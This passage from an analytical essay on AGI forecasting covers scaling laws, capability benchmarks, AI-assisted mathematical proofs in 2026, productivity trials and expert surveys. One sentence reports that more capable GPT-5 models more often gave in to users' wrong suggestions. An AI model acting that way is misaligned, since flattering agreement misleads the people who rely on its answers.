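A hundredfold increase in cost therefore lowers the loss by about 6% with the published constants and about 4% with the corrected ones. With the published constants, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from 14% to 16%, and even an ideal predictor would reach only 18%. Calling this a tiny gain and saying that scaling removed half of the error it could remove fit the formula equally well.

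The published constants also imply that, with data fixed at 14 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not get its loss below about 1.78.

These figures are extrapolations, and the formula describes data better than it extrapolates. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted it to the runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data that used less computing power, then used it to predict the larger runs, the biggest of which used 50 times as much computing power as any run in the fit. The predictions were noticeably worse than the fit, and they got worse as the gap widened. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes between updates to its weights, did better over gaps of up to a thousandfold, though they tested it only on models with up to two billion weights. The general shape of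 the curve has held up well, but there is little reason to trust its predictions to the second decimal place.

### From lower loss to new abilities

A forecast of a model's loss covers how well the model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. The loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a proof are routine, so a wrong minus sign that ruins the proof hardly affects the average.

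Gopher and Chinchilla show how loose the connection can be. With the published constants, the formula gives them losses of 1.99 and 1.94. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, that small difference went with a gain of more than seven points, to 67.5%. The gain was uneven. Chinchilla scored 31.9% in high-school mathematics, up from Gopher's 23.7%, but fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics, even though it was better at predicting mathematical text. (With four options, guessing scores 25%, and the college set has only 100 questions, so its drop may be chance.)

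Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a reason to expect a lower loss to bring broader abilities. Scaling laws originally concerned prediction on text like that in the training data. But internet text records the results of people arguing, calculating and remembering, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modelling those results. This makes a link between loss and ability plausible, but it doesn't provide a formula for that link.

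In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that new abilities could appear abruptly as models grew. They called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and large ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' scores. GPT-3's ability to do three-digit sums is an example. Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the method of scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will almost never get the whole answer right. At 80% per token it gets 11% of the answers right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Accuracy per token may therefore rise smoothly while the score stays near zero and then shoots up. When researchers score the same models by the probability they give to the right answer, many of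 the jumps turn into smooth curves.

This explains the jumps, but they are still real for tasks that need a fully correct answer. A bank can't use a transfer in which only nine digits out of ten are right, so for the bank the ability does appear suddenly. The smooth curve helps a forecaster only if someone has measured it in advance and knows how much accuracy the task requires.

Learning can also look abrupt. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, points to "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and only starts solving new ones after much more training. But when Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network, they found that the method it used to solve new examples had built up gradually in its weights before its test score improved. A sudden improvement in a score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change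 inside the model. It is also weak evidence about general intelligence, since scaling could eventually fall short whether scores improve abruptly or steadily.

### Time horizons

Because loss is such an indirect guide, forecasters prefer to track what models can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers first time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. Then they run each model, as an agent with tools, on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds. Finally they fit a curve:

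P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer (unrelated to the β in the loss formula), and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. If h is one hour and β is 0.7, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, so the model may finish much faster.

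| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic gave the figure for Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart in May.

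Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the starting date. In METR's January table, it doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, measured at 80% success. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 89 days would expect the horizon to grow 17-fold in a year, while one who assumes 196 days would expect it to grow less than fourfold.

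METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need many tasks shorter than that length and many longer ones that the model usually fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks available, the midpoint lies beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can change the estimate greatly. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore suggests that the test has too few long tasks to measure the model accurately, and researchers can't tell from it whether the trend sped up or slowed down in 2026.

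Even a reliable time horizon applies only to certain kinds of work. METR's tasks are largely self-contained and have checkable results, whereas an employee's two days of work may depend on years of knowing the firm and its customers. A 50% chance of success is also too low for a task that has to go right the first time. The trend does show that models can now carry out much longer procedures than before, at least where they have tools and can test their work. Anyone who argued from the Tower of Hanoi failures that long tasks were out of reach has to explain this progress.

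### One ability or several

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Easy benchmarks no longer distinguish between new models once they all get nearly full marks, and hard ones are useless for comparing old models. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Models with no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. The index has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

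The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch estimates that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5, so on this measure progress in 2026 continued at the faster rate but did not clearly exceed it.

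An index of this kind assumes that one number can summarise a model, so it cannot be evidence that models have one general ability. Factor analysis can test the assumption. Because newer models tend to be better at everything, Krakauer subtracted from each score on his five benchmarks the score expected from the model's release date. His single factor then accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90% but still well above the 40% to 60% typical of human test scores. A model that is better at mathematics than its release date predicts is usually better at programming than predicted too.

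Krakauer also thinks that specialisation is growing beneath this general factor. When he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as a trade-off between abilities. But most of this result follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, which with five benchmarks forces the correlations to average about −0.25, whether or not any real trade-off exists. The pattern of correlations is more informative, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. His tests did not confirm a second factor in any set of benchmarks large enough to check.

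Kearns analysed a large set of results from a public leaderboard of open-weight models and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a proxy for model size. When he included size explicitly, that factor disappeared, and the narrower abilities he extracted were better at predicting scores on benchmarks he had held back. This is good evidence for one part of the scaling view, that larger models tend to improve at many things together. The general factor may also reflect a common cause outside the model's way of thinking, much as children's scores in reading and running both rise with age.

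Neither result is evidence about abilities that the benchmarks don't test. If every test consists of short questions with known answers, the scores could move together perfectly even if the system can't learn an unfamiliar card game.

### Trends can end

Marcus has argued for years that scaling laws are not laws of nature. "They're empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out," he said in an October 2025 lecture that R&D World reported. (Moore's Law was the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.) He said the gains from scaling were already fading, citing Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he found just okay after three years of promotion.

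He is right that these regularities are empirical. Nobody has derived the loss formula from first principles in a way that guarantees it will hold for larger models, and the capability trends have even less theory behind them. Defenders usually reply that the laws have held over many powers of ten and that nobody has given a reason why they should fail at any particular size. This makes it reasonable to expect the next step to resemble the last one, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the next five steps.

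There are also known reasons why growth might slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites an estimate that developers will have used up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Text generated by models may or may not be an adequate substitute. Money is another limit. Sarma and colleagues put the growth in computing power for training leading models at four- to sixfold a year, so the hundredfold step from 1.94 to 1.81 takes about three years. Each further step costs a hundred times more again, so investors could stop paying long before the formula stopped working.

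Marcus's examples have held up less well than his principle. After GPT-5, the top score on Epoch's index rose by 17 points in about 13 months, and the longest time horizon measured by METR went from under four hours to at least 16 hours in well under a year. The trend continued despite one or two disappointing models. Moore's Law is also an awkward comparison for a sceptic, since it held for roughly half a century before it slowed, and predictions of its imminent end were wrong for most of that time.

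### What the recent gains came from

Another objection is that capability kept rising for reasons other than pretraining on more text. Since reasoning models arrived in 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, let models generate far more text before answering, and connected them to tools. Epoch's acceleration began at about the time these models arrived, and Krakauer's general score started to climb faster around mid-2024. METR tests models as agents, so its horizons include whatever the tools contribute. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on the harness. If these changes produced the progress, the trends don't support the claim that predicting more text is enough.

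The objection succeeds against the simplest form of Gwern's hypothesis. People who expected a bigger GPT-3 to reach general intelligence by prediction alone cannot count models that needed another kind of training as evidence that they were right. The objection also undermines forecasts that cite the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in support of a steeper capability trend, because the formula has no term for reinforcement learning or time spent thinking and so cannot predict their effects.

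But the objection does little to weaken the bitter lesson, because Sutton's two favoured methods were learning and search. A model that tries thousands of solutions and learns from those that pass a check is learning on a large scale, and one that explores several approaches before it answers is doing something close to search. In both cases developers are putting more computing power into a general method rather than writing rules for algebra. Someone can believe that general methods win in the end and still think that imitating human text is the wrong thing to scale up. Sutton's praise for Marcus's work on the limitations of LLMs can therefore be consistent with the bitter lesson, though R&D World describes it as a reversal.

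The effects of the new methods also can't be neatly separated from those of pretraining, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of containing a success. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in ten, the batch is almost certain to contain several. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has similarly said that improvements in pretraining make every later stage easier because the model makes fewer mistakes as it learns. He was promoting an unreleased model at the time, but the mechanism is sound. To measure how much each ingredient contributes, someone would have to train models that vary one ingredient at a time. The companies that could afford to do this at the largest scale have little reason to publish the results.

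### Continuing is different from sufficing

Sarma and colleagues distinguish the question of whether more computing power and data will continue to bring gains from the question of whether those gains will ever be sufficient for AGI. They define AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of fields. Gains could continue for a long time without producing AGI.

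They nevertheless group opinion into two camps, one that expects scaling to continue and to suffice, and one that expects it to plateau and fall short. This leaves out the view that scaling will continue but not suffice, which is coherent and perhaps quite common. Chang, for example, regards pretrained models as a necessary store of patterns, but thinks they lack a layer of control that would check their reasoning, keep track of their commitments and decide when to refuse. As evidence that further training won't supply this layer, he reports that more capable GPT-5 models were more likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestions. In his view, a larger model would have more knowledge and argue better but still lack this control. This raises the question of why a system could not learn such control, since models have already learned to check some of their working.

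The evidence that scaling will continue to improve models is fairly strong. Loss has fallen predictably as models grew, capability has risen on several independent measures, and the failures that sceptics announced in 2025 did not last. This doesn't establish that scale is enough to produce general capability, because progress could level off before then or models could improve in the wrong ways. Today's failures on unfamiliar problems don't establish that scale is insufficient either, unless they persist as models improve. Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly during 2026, as people who think scale is enough would predict, but this was a public kind of test that developers had strong incentives to master.

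Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models whose training costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect these models to score better on benchmarks, so higher scores alone won't settle the dispute. The useful evidence is whether the models also improve on new kinds of problem, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many dependent steps. If they remained brittle on these despite the extra spending, the case for a missing ingredient would be much stronger.

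A more pessimistic possibility is that current systems lack such an ingredient and also cannot invent it. Progress would then have to wait for people to invent it. This depends on whether machines can produce ideas that their makers did not already have, and extrapolations of loss or test scores give no direct evidence about that.

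## What systems have invented and what work they do

In this section, a system counts as having invented something if the result is new and correct, and if neither the people working with the model nor the search procedure around it supplied the idea.

An episode from October 2025 shows why the first condition matters. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. GPT-5's literature search was useful but produced no new solutions.

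The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before, and only the latter meet the first condition. She also described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way, as when someone first compared an atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within accepted rules, such as a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when mathematicians dropped one of Euclid's axioms and obtained new geometries.

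The condition about who supplied the idea is the hardest to apply, because inventors nearly always have help. If a supervisor suggests a method and a student uses it to prove a theorem, the student deserves credit for the proof but not for the method. Reports about AI seldom give enough detail to divide the credit in this way.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses language models in an evolutionary search. A person writes a starting program and a second program that scores results. The language models propose changes to the starting program, and the scoring program runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and includes some of them in the models' next prompts, so later changes build on them.

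AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The textbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method, which works for complex numbers, takes 48. The saving grows with larger matrices, because a program can divide them into blocks and apply the same method to the blocks. Anyone can verify with algebra that the method is correct.

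It is less clear whether the language model supplied the idea. When DeepMind's researchers switched off the evolutionary search, or used only a smaller language model, the results got worse. The search and the model both contributed, so AlphaEvolve as a whole deserves more credit for the invention than the language model inside it. In Boden's terms, the result is exploratory, since people had set both the problem and the standard of success.

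DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI's older FrontierMath collection consists of very hard problems whose writers already know the answers. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. Because the answers are known, solutions are easy to mark but don't add to what people know.

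Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer set of 68 problems, which Bloom chose from the 652 on his website that were still unsolved in August 2026. He considered them both difficult and significant. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, though it could search an offline library of mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof.

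GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. These two solutions clearly pass the test for invention, because the problems were open and the model could not have learned the answers in training. Lean confirmed the proofs. Every model worked in the same harness, whose code is public, and nobody gave GPT-6 Astra hints.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

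| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, because nearly all the money went on attempts that failed. Counting only the successful attempts would make the cost of solving an important open problem look like a few hundred dollars. Most case reports leave such failures out. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the model had also failed on other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not disclose how many.

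The low score may also understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An earlier OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release that month, which used a newer model and did not follow Epoch's rules. The 3% score therefore describes one model on one budget, and two months later it was a poor guide to what the best systems could do.

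Some AI solutions to Erdős's problems are more than routine uses of known methods. Quanta Magazine describes one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense. It is less clear how original the August results are. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had initially said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. A proof can be new even if it borrows its central idea, but the model deserves less credit than it got in the announcement.

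### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a flow that starts smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of agents had proved that this can happen when the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it.

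OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what people did:

1. Staff gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that called for a proof that flows stay smooth, and other groups the versions that called for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
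3. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this guidance found the proof, 88 hours after the effort began.

If this account is complete, people decided where to direct the effort and when to share results, and the agents came up with the mathematical ideas. It still isn't obvious how to divide the credit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

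Outsiders may also have contributed without meaning to, though this is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. They put their drafts into Codex and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he asked whether the model had trained on his sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The rumour itself also helped, because it suggested that the problem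 was worth spending millions of dollars of computing power on.

OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean version of the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two do not match, so whether each is correct is a separate question. In one lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one), the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean result needs five. Elsewhere the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

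They use a schoolroom example to explain how this can happen. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the proof in Lean. At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this factorisation equals −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would be mistaken.

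A Lean proof therefore shows that the theorem is true, provided that the statement at the top of the file is the problem people care about, but it does not show that an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem meets the condition of correctness, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check it line by line.

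### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems. That rate is low, but the problems were unsolved, and most of the results took an average of only about three hours of the computing used for ChatGPT Pro.

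Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI says most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. That would leave little room for human help, though a prompt that suggests a promising method helps much more than one that only states the problem. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

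OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for research at this level. They found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

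Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof of the most famous result, unlike other recent proofs by AI. The result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, holds that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver that got ever narrower. The Lean statement is nine lines long, which makes it easy to compare with the problem.

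Leech and colleagues say that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. By that description, the proof is combinational in Boden's scheme, which classifies ideas by how someone arrived at them. Combining old ideas can still produce a surprising result. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this one a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without also proving the full hypothesis.

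OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and people edited the paper to make it more readable. It also departed from the procedure for its proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. That proof was still unchecked in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that the result had simplified his work but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. So this release contains some inventions by the standard used here, but it is too early to count all 372 groups of results as inventions.

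### Building on other people's mathematics

Later claims raise the question of how much a system can borrow and still count as inventing. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five outside physicists compared the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, with the official problem and accepted it on 10 November. The 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished, and the committee said it did not claim to understand that proof fully.

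The proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, the model did an enormous amount of exploratory work using an approach that a person had devised. Witten sees no similar starting point for the second half of the problem, and he guesses that a solution is far off. If a system solved it soon without one, that would be much better evidence of transformational creativity.

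On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran the code through several checkers the next day and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Oxford's James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. 72news.ru reports that researchers verified the solution the following Monday, but doesn't specify what they checked beyond the code. Mathematicians were also examining a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier.

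Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. The invention therefore belongs to both of them. The finished proof does not show whether Claude would have found the approach by itself, or whether Alpöge would have found Claude's steps given more time.

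The mathematician Ana Caraiani calls the proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. That is fair, but almost every human proof relies on them too, so a test that ruled out borrowed concepts would also rule out most human inventors. Her point matters more for deciding what kind of creativity the proof shows. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems because a solution seems to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new type of mathematics would be transformational creativity, and a new connection would be combinational. Nobody can yet classify a proof whose human author admits that his summary of parts of it "might make zero sense". Deutsch, who doubts that machine learning can create explanations, could fairly say that a certified proof nobody understands does not yet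 explain anything.

These results still refute the claim that systems based on language models can produce only what people have already worked out. The best evidence comes from the Erdős problems that Astra solved in Epoch's tests, because a third party fixed the conditions in advance and counted every failure. In mathematics, at least, these systems can make new discoveries by combining and extending existing ideas. No case so far clearly shows a system replacing the framework in which people had posed a problem.

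### Research without an automatic check

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a program can reject a bad proof before a person sees it. Most research has no such program, and the evidence of what these systems can do there is weaker.

On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* later reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people may have supplied part or all of the idea, even though it was unpublished. Claude could still have contributed something the group had missed. A dated record of what the group told Claude and what Claude suggested in reply would do much to show who contributed what.

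Kirgis and colleagues set up a more controlled comparison in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering but failed at the part of the work that no program could grade, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, but they also had their own answers in mind. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate.

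AI systems may be weak at judging which ideas will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026 into forecasting questions, and scored six models on advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when choosing which of four mechanisms would make an advance possible, but only 49.1% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen at all. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

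One question was how to make opioid painkillers more effective without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 chose a plausible mechanism, but not the one researchers reported in December 2025. It predicted the researchers' result would arrive in November 2029. The models generally expected advances to come later than they did.

The models also had to propose methods of their own. GPT-5.4's proposals averaged 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the methods that succeeded. For feasibility, proposals from all the models, including GPT-5.4, scored between 4.8 and 6.0. This is weak evidence about invention, because a good method would lose marks if it differed from the published one. The yes-or-no questions are also hard for people, since the timing of an advance depends partly on funding and luck. The study is more relevant to whether a laboratory should let a model choose its projects.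 It gives good reason not to let GPT-5.4 choose them, but the systems behind the autumn's proofs are newer.

### What happens in paid work

Most paid work doesn't require inventing anything, so a system could be very useful without passing the test above. The best early evidence on how useful AI is came from a randomised trial METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

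METR's February 2026 update suggested that AI now saved programmers time. Returning programmers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval that also included zero. METR doubted these estimates because many programmers now refused to join, or withheld certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. If they withheld the tasks on which AI helped most, the true benefit was larger than estimated.

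Programmers working with AI can correct its mistakes. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents working alone. It contains 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a product or editing a video, that clients had paid professionals to complete. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the professional's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. The projects require working with several kinds of file, visual judgement and attention to a client's wishes, which METR's time-horizon tasks mostly leave out. The launch score measures the agents of 2025, so it doesn't show how well the systems of late 2026 would do.

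Other studies measure what programmers produce once AI tools are in ordinary use. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that code contributions had doubled, but a contribution is only a change to a program and may be trivial or never reach a user. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, and that downloads did not rise to match.

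A capable tool could produce such a result if coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take the other 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The team can then make about 30% more releases in the same time. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more, because the remaining work would take as long as before.

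A less capable tool could also have produced these figures. Much of the extra code may have been unnecessary, or may have fixed mistakes in other AI-written code. Downloads may not have risen because users want little more software, however good it is. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to track how long individual changes waited for a reviewer, how much of each change people rewrote, and whether it was still in use months later. Long waits for good changes would suggest that the organisation was slow, and heavy rewriting would suggest that the tool was weak.

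## What experts say, and how far to trust it

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI had affected their working speed, even after finishing the tasks. Experts who predict when AGI will arrive face a much harder question, and most of them will wait years to learn whether they were right. But some have seen unpublished systems and results, so their opinions may reflect information missing from the public evidence.

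### What researchers answered

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. It received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly at universities and 19% from corporate researchers (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of respondents were students. In the best-known result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the same figure.

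That 76% probably covers only some of the 475 respondents, because AAAI let them choose their topics. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the figure is based on between 147 and 261 people with a particular interest in the subject. They were also judging a method, not predicting a date. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* goes further than they did, since someone can think scaling is insufficient and still regard it as part of the right path.

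Among respondents who chose the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Symbolic techniques apply explicit rules, as Lean does when it checks a proof. But only 37.4% said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, so most of them would not deny that an LLM reasons merely because it makes mistakes.

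AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so its results can be compared over time (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 at 50%. AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the subtitle. But those researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the systems behind the recent mathematical results existed.

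More recent answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

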